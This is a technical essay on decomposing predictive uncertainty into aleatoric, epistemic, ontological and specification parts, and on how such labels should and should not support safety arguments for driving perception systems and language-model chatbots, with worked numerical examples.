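Aldomà and colleagues give a partial answer. They accept that estimating the density of complex inputs is often infeasible, and they suggest substitutes, such as measuring density in the features a network has learned or comparing it with the density under a background model. They ask only for a graded approximation. They don't discuss the argument about representations, but the first substitute is consistent with it, because anyone who measures distance in learned features has chosen which differences between pictures count. A developer can defend that choice with tests, as with any other detector, but not by appealing to the laws of probability.

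They also concede that the combined number doesn't show where the uncertainty comes from. A low p(x, y | D) could mean an unusual image, a noisy label or a model that fits poorly. The car's developer would have to report the factors separately to choose a remedy.

### Ontological uncertainty

Even a perfect density estimate for camera images would cover only what the camera records and what the developer chose to model. Gansch and Adee, engineers at Bosch who work on automated driving, use "ontological uncertainty" to mean "complete ignorance in the model of a relevant aspect" of the system (*System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, 2020). In their example, an astronomer models a universe of two planets. If the model treats the planets as points when their mass is unevenly distributed, the uncertainty is epistemic, and a more detailed model reduces it. If there is an unknown third planet,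 the uncertainty is ontological, and the astronomer has to reformulate the model to include it.

They list four ways to cope with uncertainty, adapted from a standard classification for faults:

- **Prevention** avoids the situation, for example with a simpler design or by restricting where the car may drive.
- **Removal** finds the gap and closes it, through safety analysis during development or by observing cars in use.
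- **Tolerance** lets the system cope with the gap, for example with overlapping sensors or a network that reports its epistemic uncertainty.
- **Forecasting** estimates how much uncertainty remains, to support the decision to release the product.

A monitor that uses the epistemic uncertainty estimate is a form of tolerance. Gansch and Adee think tolerance can hardly cope with ontological uncertainty, because the developer can build only so much knowledge into the system. They prefer to remove the uncertainty by observing the system in use. Their doubt about tolerance seems too pessimistic about sensors, since a radar that detects any solid object ahead could stop the car for a deer even if nobody had modelled deer. But it is a fair warning about a monitor that depends on the same network as the classifier.

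They also give a numerical example in which the road contains cars with probability 0.6, pedestrians with probability 0.3 and unknown objects with probability 0.1. Writing down an "unknown" entry makes the engineer consider how the classifier would respond to an unknown object. But the 0.1 is the engineer's own estimate, not a network's output, and the example includes no way to check it.

Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, gives a general reason for this. Every prediction rests on a finite list of variables and categories, and whatever is missing from the list "does not appear as wider error bars; it does not appear at all." The article is a review with no experiments, and Fauriat discloses that a language model wrote its prose, so the claim rests on the argument alone.

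The argument is sound, as a comparison of two possible worlds shows. The training pictures and the picture now in front of the car are the same in both worlds, but in one, deer stand still when a car approaches, and in the other, they jump into its path. An uncertainty figure is calculated from the training data, the network and the current picture, so it is the same in both worlds even though the danger differs. Adding networks or changing the formula cannot alter this, because the calculation would still have the same inputs in both worlds.

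The deer example shows the same gap more directly. When all five networks give "pedestrian" a probability of 0.02, the low probability and the low uncertainty are both correct, because a deer is not a pedestrian. The mistake is the plan to drive on whenever there is no pedestrian, and none of the classifier's outputs measures whether that plan is sound. The braking software receives only the number 0.02, without the assumption behind it. Fauriat describes the same pattern in chains of engineering models, where each model uses the previous model's conditional result as if it were a fact.

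A second model that checks whether the first is adequate would help with some omissions, but it needs its own list of things to check. Fauriat therefore calls out-of-distribution detection a proxy that works inside the model's frame. The proxy can still be useful, because its score may well rise when something omitted appears. Tests can show how often that happens for objects someone thought to include, but they cannot measure the risk from the others.

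### Epistemic uncertainty under another name

One objection to all three proposals is that unfamiliarity is just another thing the developer doesn't know. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* takes this view and divides epistemic uncertainty into variation between training runs, variation between datasets, model bias, and uncertainty about whether the input lies where the training data are informative. The last is effectively domain uncertainty. Malinin and Gales acknowledged in 2018 that the usual Bayesian approach includes distributional uncertainty in model uncertainty, and Gansch and Adee admit that the boundary between epistemic and ontological uncertainty is blurred.

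The reply is right as a matter of definition. A developer can learn about deer, a new town or a third planet, so each uncertainty is a lack of knowledge that someone could in principle remedy. But a developer who says that the epistemic figure "includes" unfamiliarity is making a claim about a calculation, and that figure may not reflect unfamiliarity when the networks agree. Merging the categories makes it easier to confuse the definition with the calculation.

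The proposals also differ in what they add. Distributional uncertainty adds a way of training, though its inventors stopped treating it as a separate category. Domain uncertainty adds a measurement that the classifier doesn't make, so it can raise an alarm even when the predictions are confident, if the measurement passes its tests. Ontological uncertainty adds no measurement, but it is a reason to keep looking for omissions even when all the figures are low.

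A label is worth having if it leads an engineer to do something different.

| Situation | What is missing | What would help | Does a third label change the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A velomobile, rare in the training set | Labelled examples | Collect more of them | No, "epistemic" already suggests this |
| A blurred shape at night | A measurement | Add a heat camera | No, though "irreducible" may hide the option |
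| Closed delivery pods in a town the fleet has never visited | Data from that town | Collect data there, or keep the car out | Yes, it warns against buying more pictures from home |
| A strange object ahead, with the monitor's alarm on | Time to find out | Slow down or refuse to rely on the classifier | No, the response is the same for every label |
| Animals absent from the hazard analysis | A category and a plan for it | Revise the analysis, add a sensor that detects any obstacle, restrict use meanwhile | Yes, no figure from the classifier would prompt this |

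A third label therefore rarely matters while a car is driving. The car can brake, slow down or hand over control, and a reliable warning is more useful for this than an explanation of the cause. A domain score is worth using on the road only if refusing inputs by that score prevents more harm than refusing them by total uncertainty, at the same rate of needless stops.

Developers should use realistic inputs to measure what share of a monitor's alarms are correct. Suppose a monitor flags 95% of unfamiliar pictures and 1% of familiar ones. In a test set with 20% unfamiliar pictures, 96% of its alarms are correct. On the road, if one picture in 10,000 is unfamiliar, fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct.

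During development, the labels matter more because the remedies compete for funding. Taking more pictures on the same streets, collecting them in another town, adding a new sensor and redoing the hazard analysis are separate projects. An engineer can't choose between them from a high or low epistemic figure alone, but doesn't need the third label if they already know which project the problem calls for.

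## Applying the split to language models

"Irreducible" is even harder to apply to a language model than to a car's image classifier, because a chatbot can ask its user what a question meant, while the classifier has to work with the picture it gets. The standard calculation also needs changes, because the output is open-ended text and there is usually only one model.

### From classes to free text

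The entropy formula requires a list of possible outputs and a probability for each. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it can word the same answer in many ways. If someone asks a model ten times for the capital of France, it might return "Paris" five times and "The capital is Paris" five times. Counting these as two different outputs gives an entropy of 0.69 nats, although the answer never changed. A common remedy is semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning before calculating the entropy and gives zero in this example.

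Semantic entropy measures total uncertainty. Splitting it into aleatoric and epistemic parts normally takes several models, and training several large language models is too expensive for most developers. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tests a cheaper substitute that prompts ChatGPT with five different sets of worked examples and treats the results as an ensemble. On 200 questions, the average estimate of aleatoric uncertainty was 0.13 for both ambiguous and unambiguous questions.

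Grünefeld and colleagues measure how sensitive one model's prediction is to small changes in its weights, so they don't need an ensemble. Their combined aleatoric and epistemic estimate predicted whether answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.63 on TruthfulQA, where false answers often sound plausible. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, it was close to chance. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026), Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues used the same method to track uncertainty token by token as small models worked through school mathematics problems. How the uncertainty changed along the way predicted whether the final answer was correct with an AUROC of up to 0.81, but the epistemic figure alone was a slightly worse predictor than the aleatoric figures.

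### Questions with several right answers

Most tests of these estimators use questions with one correct answer, such as which hormone someone with type 1 diabetes lacks (insulin). *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) examines the estimators on questions with several correct answers, such as which medication to take for type 2 diabetes (metformin is one).

They write p* for the true distribution over right answers and p for the model's distribution, and split the expected log loss:

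expected log loss = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p)

The first term is aleatoric uncertainty. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is epistemic uncertainty, defined here as the distance between the model's prediction and the truth. An ensemble's disagreement doesn't measure this distance directly.

When a question has one right answer, epistemic uncertainty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives that answer. High entropy then guarantees high epistemic uncertainty. For example, if a model splits its probability evenly between two answers, the right one gets at most 0.5, so the epistemic uncertainty is at least 0.69 nats. Low entropy usually means low epistemic uncertainty, as long as the model is rarely confident and wrong.

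The guarantee disappears when a question has two right answers. A model that splits its probability evenly between two answers matches the truth if both are equally likely, but is 0.69 nats from it if only one is right. Tomov and colleagues prove that nothing calculated from the model's prediction alone can distinguish these cases. Mutual information doesn't solve the problem either. If half the models in an ensemble always give one answer and half always give the other, mutual information is at its maximum even though the ensemble's average may match the truth exactly. This is a fair objection to mutual information if the system uses the average, though each model on its own would still be far from the truth.

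They estimated p* by counting how often each right answer appears in English Wikipedia together with keywords from the question. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", they found 188 mentions of Elsa and 91 of Anna, which gives probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. They did this for 468 questions from the MAQA dataset and 2,553 from AmbigQA, and used TriviaQA for comparison.

The tests covered seven estimators on three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions. An estimator's score is the chance that, of two questions, the one with the higher estimate also has the higher true epistemic uncertainty, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows each estimator's range of scores across the six models, except for mutual information, where the range is across two ensembles of three models each.

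| Estimator | TriviaQA (one right answer) | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Probability of the likeliest answer | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Entropy weighted by similarity of meaning | 0.73–0.86 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Whether a wrong answer in the prompt sways the model | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Linear probe of the model's internal activations | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
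| Small neural network on the same activations | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Mutual information | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Mutual information was consistently good on TriviaQA but no better than guessing on MAQA. The estimators' performance dropped slightly less on AmbigQA, where many questions have one dominant answer. *MAQA* (2024), which introduced the MAQA dataset, also reports a smaller drop on AmbigQA than on MAQA. On the most ambiguous questions that Tomov and colleagues tested, many scores fell below 0.5, which means that higher estimates went with lower true uncertainty.

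The problem was worse in larger models. As Gemma 3 grew from 1 to 27 billion weights, the score for semantic entropy rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA. Tomov and colleagues suggest that small models often don't know the right answers and produce arbitrary ones, so their high entropy still coincides with high epistemic uncertainty.

These scores depend on treating Wikipedia's counts as the truth. A model that always answers "Elsa" is never wrong, but it has about 0.89 nats of epistemic uncertainty under this definition (using the probability of 0.01 that Tomov and colleagues assign to answers a model never gives). The instruction-following versions similarly gave a single answer to most questions, so their low scores don't show that the estimators would miss wrong answers. Similar results from other text collections don't answer this objection. The objection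 doesn't affect the proof, which holds for any true distribution.

### Ambiguity that a question would remove

Someone who asks "Who is the president of this country?" has one country in mind. Hou and colleagues handle such questions by clarifying the input. A language model writes several clarified versions, for example by adding that the country is the US. The model under test answers each version, and the entropy of the combined answers splits into two parts:

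total = mutual information between answer and clarification + average entropy after clarification

This is the ensemble formula with clarifications in place of networks and the labels swapped. The disagreement across clarifications is now the aleatoric part, and the average entropy stands for the epistemic part.

The aleatoric estimate detected ambiguous AmbigQA questions with an AUROC of 0.717, compared with 0.549 for semantic entropy. Its AUROC rose to 0.898 with the dataset's own clarifications, so writing good clarifications accounts for much of the remaining difficulty.

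Hou and colleagues call the uncertainty from an ambiguous prompt "irreducible no matter how well a model learns", but also suggest letting the user choose among possible clarifications. In *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025), Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues point out that these conflict, because if the user's reply removes the uncertainty, it was reducible. They would call any uncertainty epistemic if an available experiment can reduce it, and they count a question to the user as an experiment. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) keeps the aleatoric label because, it argues, even a perfect model could not resolve an ambiguous prompt.

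Both sides are right about different remedies, since asking the user would reveal which country they meant and more training would not. The label still matters in an acceptance claim. Suppose a hospital's chatbot has to recommend a dose for a child, but the nurse hasn't given the child's weight. If the developer dismisses the uncertainty as irreducible by labelling it aleatoric, the hospital accepts dosing errors that asking for the weight would have prevented.

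Kirchhof and colleagues argue in their *Position* paper that the two-part split is too narrow for language models that hold conversations and use tools. Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on whether the system will gather more information, here by asking another question or searching the web. They propose three research directions instead.

The first is underspecification, which arises because a general-purpose system may not know what task the user wants done, or may lack some context. The release date of the first Harry Potter film, for instance, depends on the country. If t is the task, x the request and y the answer, then

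P(y | x) = Σ P(y | t) P(t | x), summed over the possible tasks

A language model could know the right answer for every task and still be uncertain which answer to give when a question is ambiguous. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a finding that 56% of the test questions in a collection of Google queries were ambiguous.

Another proposal is for systems to learn by asking follow-up questions. These questions only have to help with the current request, whereas active learning chooses examples that will improve the model in general. The system must judge whether the user is likely to know the answer, and when to stop asking so that the user doesn't lose patience.

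Finally, a system can express its remaining uncertainty in words by listing the competing answers, explaining why it can't decide between them and saying what information would help. Kirchhof and colleagues concede that a number is better when another program has to act on it, and that the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" remain useful for choosing training data. Their argument is convincing for conversations, but they propose a research agenda and don't provide a tested measure of underspecification.

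### A separate term for the user's intent

*Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues, 2026) adds a third component, specification uncertainty, which is how much the expected loss of the best possible prediction would fall if the user's intent were known. The loss that would still remain is residual aleatoric uncertainty, and the model's own excess loss is epistemic uncertainty.

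In practice, they estimate all three from an ensemble that answers several clarified versions of the request. For an intent z and a model θ, let q_zθ be the model's prediction when it is given that intent. Let q_θ be the average of one model's predictions over the intents, and q the average over all models. With log loss, the parts are:

- residual aleatoric = average of H(q_zθ)
- specification = average of H(q_θ) − average of H(q_zθ)
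- epistemic = H(q) − average of H(q_θ)

One of their examples is the question "Who won the race?" Suppose Ann and Ben were the only runners in two races, one on Saturday and one on Sunday, and the user is equally likely to mean either race. The table gives the probability that each of two models assigns to "Ann".

| | Saturday's race | Sunday's race | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
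| Model 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The overall average is 0.6, which has an entropy of 0.673 nats. The four separate predictions have an average entropy of 0.417, which is the residual aleatoric part. The two models' averages, 0.5 and 0.7, have an average entropy of 0.652. The specification part is therefore 0.652 − 0.417 = 0.235, and the epistemic part is 0.673 − 0.652 = 0.021. Under the usual formula, all 0.652 nats would count as aleatoric, even though asking "Which race?" could remove more than a third of that uncertainty.

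The term also corrects a mistake in the earlier clarification method. "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?" needs no clarification, yet a model that matched the true distribution exactly would still have an entropy of 0.63 nats. Hou and colleagues' formula counts all of that entropy as epistemic, which implies that the model could still be improved. They state their assumption that ambiguous input is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty.

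Vashurin and colleagues tested their three terms on 1,971 AmbigQA questions and on 1,000 pairs of reading passages. In each pair, one passage was intact and the other lacked the information needed to answer a question. A separate language model wrote five clarifications for each input. The table shows the range of AUROCs across three ensembles for detecting unclear inputs and wrong answers to clear ones. The last row is for ordinary total uncertainty, calculated without clarifications.

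| Figure | Unclear passages | Unclear AmbigQA questions | Errors on clear passages | Errors on clear AmbigQA questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 0.77–0.79 | 0.60–0.67 | 0.55–0.66 | 0.53–0.72 |
| Residual aleatoric | 0.54–0.58 | 0.51–0.54 | 0.71–0.75 | 0.72–0.81 |
| Epistemic | 0.52–0.53 | 0.44–0.55 | 0.61–0.67 | 0.54–0.68 |
| Ordinary total | 0.73–0.78 | 0.49–0.50 | 0.75–0.78 | 0.77–0.84 |

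Specification uncertainty was the best detector of unclear inputs, by a small margin on the passages and a clear one on AmbigQA, where the ordinary total was no better than guessing. It also did best on pictures with parts hidden and spoken passages with information removed. However, the ordinary total detected errors better than the residual aleatoric term with every ensemble on both datasets, so a developer who only wants to catch wrong answers to clear questions gains nothing from the split.

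The error results also cast doubt on the name "residual aleatoric". A clear factual question has one right answer and no randomness, so a figure that detects errors on such questions must reflect missing knowledge. In the race example, both races are over and anyone can look up who won. The 0.417 nats are therefore all ignorance, and more than 40% of them come from Model 2, whose prediction for Sunday's race favors no one. The new formula separates out the user's intent, but like the usual one it counts ignorance within a single model's prediction as noise.

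The same distribution over answers can come from a clear question with a random answer or an unclear question with a definite one. Answers alone cannot separate these cases, so the split also depends on the model that writes the clarifications. If that model writes only clarifications about Saturday's race, the part of the uncertainty attributed to the unclear question is zero.

*From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating ambiguity without using the answers. If neither model knew who won either race, all four probabilities would be 0.5 and the specification estimate would be zero, although the question would be just as ambiguous. The proposed method therefore groups the clarifications by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups. Averaged over three benchmarks, it detected ambiguity slightly better than the answer-based approach (AUROC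 0.633 against 0.609), and it used between a quarter and a twenty-sixth as many output tokens. Which method is better depends on whether the system can look up the answer. If it can't, and it doesn't know who won either race, it gains nothing from learning which one the user meant, so zero is a sensible estimate of the benefit of asking. If it has web search, the ambiguity still matters because it has to know which result to look for.

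### What a safety argument can still use

The developer of the hospital chatbot can use variation among sampled answers as a warning sign of errors on questions with one right answer. The developer's safety argument must then include evidence that the hospital's questions all have one right answer, or that the system first identifies those that don't. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) finds that knowing whether a question is ambiguous helps to predict errors from uncertainty, but its models need training data with ambiguity labels. When a question has several acceptable treatments, variation among the answers is not a sign of error, so the developer should check each proposed treatment against the medical guidelines.

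Even on questions with one right answer, the alarm misses errors that the model repeats every time. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (2026) argues that most current methods measure only whether a model's answers are consistent, so they cannot detect a wrong answer that the model gives consistently. To find such errors, the developer has to compare the chatbot's doses with correct ones, as with an ensemble whose networks agree on a wrong answer.

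Specification uncertainty can support the narrower claim that the chatbot asks for missing information when it needs to. To test this, the developer can remove the weight, age or diagnosis from real requests and record how often the chatbot asks for the missing detail. The trial should also count needless questions. It should include nurses who don't know the answer, because the formula assumes that the user can always supply the intent. If the weight is unavailable, the chatbot has to refuse to recommend a dose or pass the request to a doctor.

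The uncertainty that remains after the nurse replies is not necessarily acceptable, whether the formula classifies it as aleatoric or epistemic. The developer can give the model the relevant page of the dosing guidelines and ask again. If the answers then agree on the correct dose, the model was missing a fact that the hospital already had.

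## Rewriting a safety argument that rests on the split

Safety engineers also use the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic", but mostly to describe what they know about a system and its surroundings, not figures calculated from a network's outputs. If a safety argument switches between the two uses, readers can mistake a low uncertainty figure from the network for a sign that the engineers know the system and its surroundings well. To rewrite the argument, an assessor has to replace each label with the causes, tests and remedies it stands for.

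### How safety engineers use the terms

In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd define assurance uncertainty as a lack of knowledge, and therefore of confidence, about whether a safety argument is complete and valid. It can come from an environment too varied to describe fully, from imperfect sensors and limited samples, or from the technical system itself.

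Burton and Herd grade uncertainty on the first four levels of a scale by the economist Sheila Dow. Suppose a pedestrian classifier has completed 3,000 test encounters without a miss. Level 1 is chance, since nobody can tell whether the next encounter will be one of the rare misses. Level 2 is the statistical error in the measured miss rate. Level 3 concerns whether the evidence is complete, for example whether any of the tests took place in snow. Level 4 concerns whether anyone understands the streets and the network well enough to know what to test. Another 3,000 encounters on the same dry streets would reduce only the level 2 uncertainty. According to Burton and Herd, uncertainty becomes harder to quantify at each level, until people have to rely on judgement alone.

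Sensor noise can also be classified in different ways. Kendall and Gal call it aleatoric, while Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, list it as a separate source of uncertainty, alongside effects such as lens flare and radar reflections from manhole covers. An engineer who could fit a better sensor might call it epistemic. Each choice is defensible, but the same blurred night image could then be treated as irreducible noise in one safety argument and as a gap in knowledge in another. Naming the specific cause, such as "motion blur at this exposure time", avoids this inconsistency.

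In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe a release process that uses the split, for a BMW system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres an hour while the driver looks elsewhere. They treat a sensor's failure to detect a particular pedestrian as aleatoric, and uncertainty about how often the sensor fails as epistemic, because more test encounters would narrow the estimate. They find the distinction helpful for understanding a complex system but "not crucial", since they can express both kinds of uncertainty as probabilities and combine them in one estimate of the risk.

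### Whether the standards require the split

A developer might defend the split by appealing to the standards for road vehicles. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers hazards that arise although nothing has broken, such as those caused by a perception system that isn't good enough for the street it is on. Developers have to identify these weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for an emergency braking system, summarises the process as judging whether the risk is acceptable and then making hazardous behaviour less likely in both known and unknown scenarios. The division between known and unknown scenarios differs from the one between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Adee's thesis on carrying out this analysis does separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, but as part of its own modelling framework.

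ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends the approach to AI. One clause covers deriving safety requirements "to manage uncertainty", but the headings and introduction never mention the two kinds. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through the example of a network that has to recognise stop signs. Hawkins derives measurable requirements from the car's speed, its braking and the number of signs on the road, without splitting the network's uncertainty. The network must detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames where one stands within 80 metres on the car's path, and must place it within 1.2 metres of its true position.

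The split appears in DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a German specification for uncertainty quantification in machine learning. But it is in an annex marked "informative", which means the annex imposes no requirements. The headings of the requirements clause include calibration, overconfidence and statistical confidence. If a developer says that ISO 21448 or ISO/PAS 8800 requires the split, an assessor should ask which clause requires it.

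### Arguing against each claim

Assurance 2.0, a framework Bloomfield and Rushby proposed in 2021, is useful for the rewriting because it requires engineers to argue against their own claims. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts as a positive view, a negative view and an account of the remaining risk and confidence. The negative view consists of defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false or the evidence might not support it. The engineers answer each defeater, change the claim, or record what remains unresolved as an assurance deficit.

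### The acceptance claim

In its usual wording, the acceptance claim is:

> The classifier's remaining errors occur where aleatoric uncertainty is high. They are irreducible and can be accepted.

A safety argument that accepts a model's remaining errors because they are aleatoric assumes that the aleatoric figure measures noise, that the developer can't reduce that noise, and that the errors are rare enough to tolerate. The first assumption often fails, because small training sets, narrow networks and errors shared by every member of an ensemble can all change the aleatoric figure. Even when the figure is right, either of the other two assumptions can be false.

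Adding an infrared camera to the car shows how. All the figures in this example are invented. The car's existing camera takes 10,000 night pictures of a faint dark shape in the road, of which 400 show a person and the rest show posts or shadows. A network that has learned everything it can from such pictures gives each one a 0.04 probability of showing a person. If failing to brake for a pedestrian is 19 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the car brakes only when that probability is above 0.05, so it doesn't brake for any of the 400 people. The aleatoric uncertainty is 0.168 nats per picture and the epistemic uncertainty is zero, and both figures are correct for the existing camera.

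The developer then adds the infrared camera and trains the network on labelled infrared pictures. Suppose the camera shows a warm shape for 90% of the people and for 5% of everything else.

| Infrared reading | People | Other shapes | Probability of a person | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 360 | 480 | 0.43 | Brakes |
| Cold | 40 | 9,120 | 0.004 | Drives on |

The car now misses 40 people instead of 400, but it makes 480 needless stops. With each type of error weighted as before, the total loss falls from 7,600 to 1,240. The average aleatoric figure falls only by half, to 0.083 nats. For the warm shapes it rises to 0.683, even though these are the cases where the car now stops for people. So the errors were reducible, and the aleatoric figure is a poor guide to how much the new camera helps.

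The usual acceptance claim therefore fails. A high aleatoric figure may be a good reason to check the sensors, but it can't justify accepting an error. To justify that, the developer needs a measured miss rate and a record of the remedies considered, with reasons for rejecting any not adopted. Rueß and Burton suggest that developers should make a system as certain as is reasonably possible, by analogy with the rule that they should make risks as low as reasonably practicable. Under such a rule, a developer could argue that the infrared camera would cost more than the harm it prevents, and others could check that argument. Saying only that the uncertainty is aleatoric doesn't address whether the developer could reasonably have reduced it.

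A better claim would be:

> With 95% confidence, the car fails to brake for fewer than 1 in 1,000 pedestrians on the listed night routes, at up to 50 kilometres an hour and with both cameras working. Doubling the size of the network and the number of night pictures did not lower this rate. The safety board accepted the remaining harm after comparing it with the cost of another sensor.

The argument should record as a deficit whatever the tests didn't cover. The infrared camera may miss people in thick insulated clothing, or confuse them with posts heated by the sun. If it fails under the same conditions as the ordinary camera, such as fog, it will help less than the table suggests.

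### The improvement claim

The improvement claim usually reads like this:

> Epistemic uncertainty is high for velomobiles, so more training data will remove it.

More data will lower a high estimate of epistemic uncertainty only if the estimate is high because examples are missing, the new data contain those examples, and the network can learn from them. New data often don't contain the missing examples in useful numbers. If velomobiles appear in one street picture in 100,000, another million pictures will contain about ten of them.

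The extra pictures could even do harm. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of an international technical report, warns that reinforcing a model with more known instances can steer it away from rarer but real behaviours. For example, a classifier trained on more ordinary bicycles may improve on average but get worse at recognising velomobiles.

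The developer tests the claim directly in a small pilot. It hires some velomobiles, photographs them with different riders on different streets, and retrains the network on increasing numbers of these pictures. The results below are invented and are for 500 separate test encounters.

| Velomobile pictures in the training set | Share of velomobile encounters missed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 40% |
| 210 | 15% |
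| 410 | 14% |

The first 200 new pictures helped a lot, which supports the claim that examples were missing. The next 200 changed the miss rate by one percentage point, which is within the sampling error. If most of the remaining misses are distant velomobiles that cover only a few pixels, a sharper camera may be a better purchase than more pictures. The developer should also retrain the original network a few times with new seeds to see how much the miss rate varies by chance, and check that the new pictures haven't made the network worse at detecting ordinary pedestrians.

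Of the three claims, this one is the easiest to repair, because the developer can carry out the promised improvement and measure it. But it is a prediction about a future network, so it can't support the safety of the car on sale today. The rewritten version should cover both:

> Adding 200 labelled velomobile pictures from the named test streets reduced the share of velomobile encounters that the network missed from 40% to 15%, with a 95% upper bound of about 18%. More pictures of this kind are unlikely to reduce misses much further. Until a later network meets the target, the car will not drive itself on roads where velomobiles are common.

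The developer still has to record that nobody has tested the system on other rare vehicles, or on velomobiles in other towns or weather. The operating restriction also has a weakness, because it depends on someone knowing which roads velomobiles use.

### The detection claim

The detection claim is the most ambitious of the three:

> The epistemic figure rises on unfamiliar inputs, so a monitor that reads it will catch them.

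Burton and Herd analyse a claim of this type for a pedestrian recognition system and find three gaps. Engineers have trouble defining an unfamiliar input because they can't completely define a pedestrian. They also have trouble measuring how well a detector works, because unfamiliar inputs are rare and a test can contain only the ones somebody thought of. Finally, they may not know whether unfamiliarity causes the errors that matter, since a network can misjudge an ordinary picture and still be right about a strange one.

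Some invented figures show what the claim would mean even if the monitor worked fairly well. Suppose 1% of the objects the car meets are unfamiliar, and the monitor catches 80% of them and gives a false alarm for 5% of the familiar ones. For 100,000 encounters, that gives:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Familiar | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,750 | 94,250 | 100,000 |

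About 14% of the alarms are real, and 0.2% of all encounters involve an unfamiliar object that goes unflagged. A car that slows down at every alarm would slow down in about one encounter in 17. Its makers might then raise the threshold. If this reduced false alarms to 1% of familiar objects and the catch rate to 60%, about 38% of the alarms would be real, but the number of unflagged unfamiliar objects would double to 400.

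The table also doesn't show how many accidents the monitor prevents. Suppose the classifier makes a dangerous error on 200 of the 1,000 unfamiliar objects. If the monitor's misses are spread evenly, 40 of these errors pass without an alarm. But if the networks confidently agree on the dangerous errors, as they did about the deer, a monitor that relies on their disagreement could miss all 200 and still catch 80% of unfamiliar objects. So a developer has to report the catch rate for dangerous errors as well as for unfamiliar objects.

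A general detection claim isn't defensible on present evidence, but a claim about named kinds of object can be. It doesn't need the word "epistemic", because any score that passes the tests will do. Suppose the developer has run 100 encounters with each of three kinds of object, and the monitor caught 80 of each. The 95% interval for each catch rate then runs from about 71% to 87%, which would support this claim:

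> The monitor flags at least 70% of encounters with deer, fallen loads and closed delivery pods, early enough for the car to stop from 50 kilometres an hour. It gives false alarms in at most 5% of ordinary encounters on the listed routes. For all other objects, the car relies on a radar that stops it for any solid obstacle.

The last sentence follows one of Burton and Herd's remedies by simplifying the requirement so that the system must detect every obstacle, human or not. Then nobody has to decide whether a deer is unfamiliar. But the radar needs its own safety tests and will cause some needless stops.

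The deficit here is the largest of the three. The share of unfamiliar objects on the road is a guess, and the list of tested object types leaves out any that nobody thought of, which is the problem of ontological uncertainty. Burton and Herd recommend treating assurance as a loop that continues after release. If observations on the road show that an assumption was wrong, the operator may have to restrict the car or withdraw it until the engineers have a new argument.

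### Measuring failures without the split

The rewritten claims mostly rest on counting failures. The simplest argument of this kind needs no uncertainty figures from the network. If the car misses a share p of pedestrians, the probability of no misses in n independent encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 0.1% and n at 3,000, this is about 5%. So if the car misses no one in 3,000 encounters, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is close to 0.1%. In general the bound is about 3/n, so a bound of one in a million takes about three million encounters without a miss.

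This argument covers confident errors, shared errors and errors that no formula would flag, as long as they turn up in the test. It requires that the encounters are independent and representative of the roads where the car will drive, and that the network doesn't change after the test.

Video frames are not independent. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car covers 80 metres in just under six seconds, so at ten frames a second it records about 58 frames of the same stop sign. A test of 3,000 frames might contain only 52 signs, and the upper bound on the share of signs missed would then be almost 6%. Similarly, a network could meet the 95% requirement in Hawkins's example by missing two frames of every sign, which is probably harmless, or by missing one sign in 20 completely.

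An average can also hide a group that the car always fails. Suppose one encounter in 10,000 involves a velomobile and the car misses every velomobile. It would still have a 74% chance of getting through 3,000 random encounters without a miss, and the claim that it misses fewer than 0.1% of people would still be true. Groups at special risk therefore need separate tests, and somebody has to identify those groups first.

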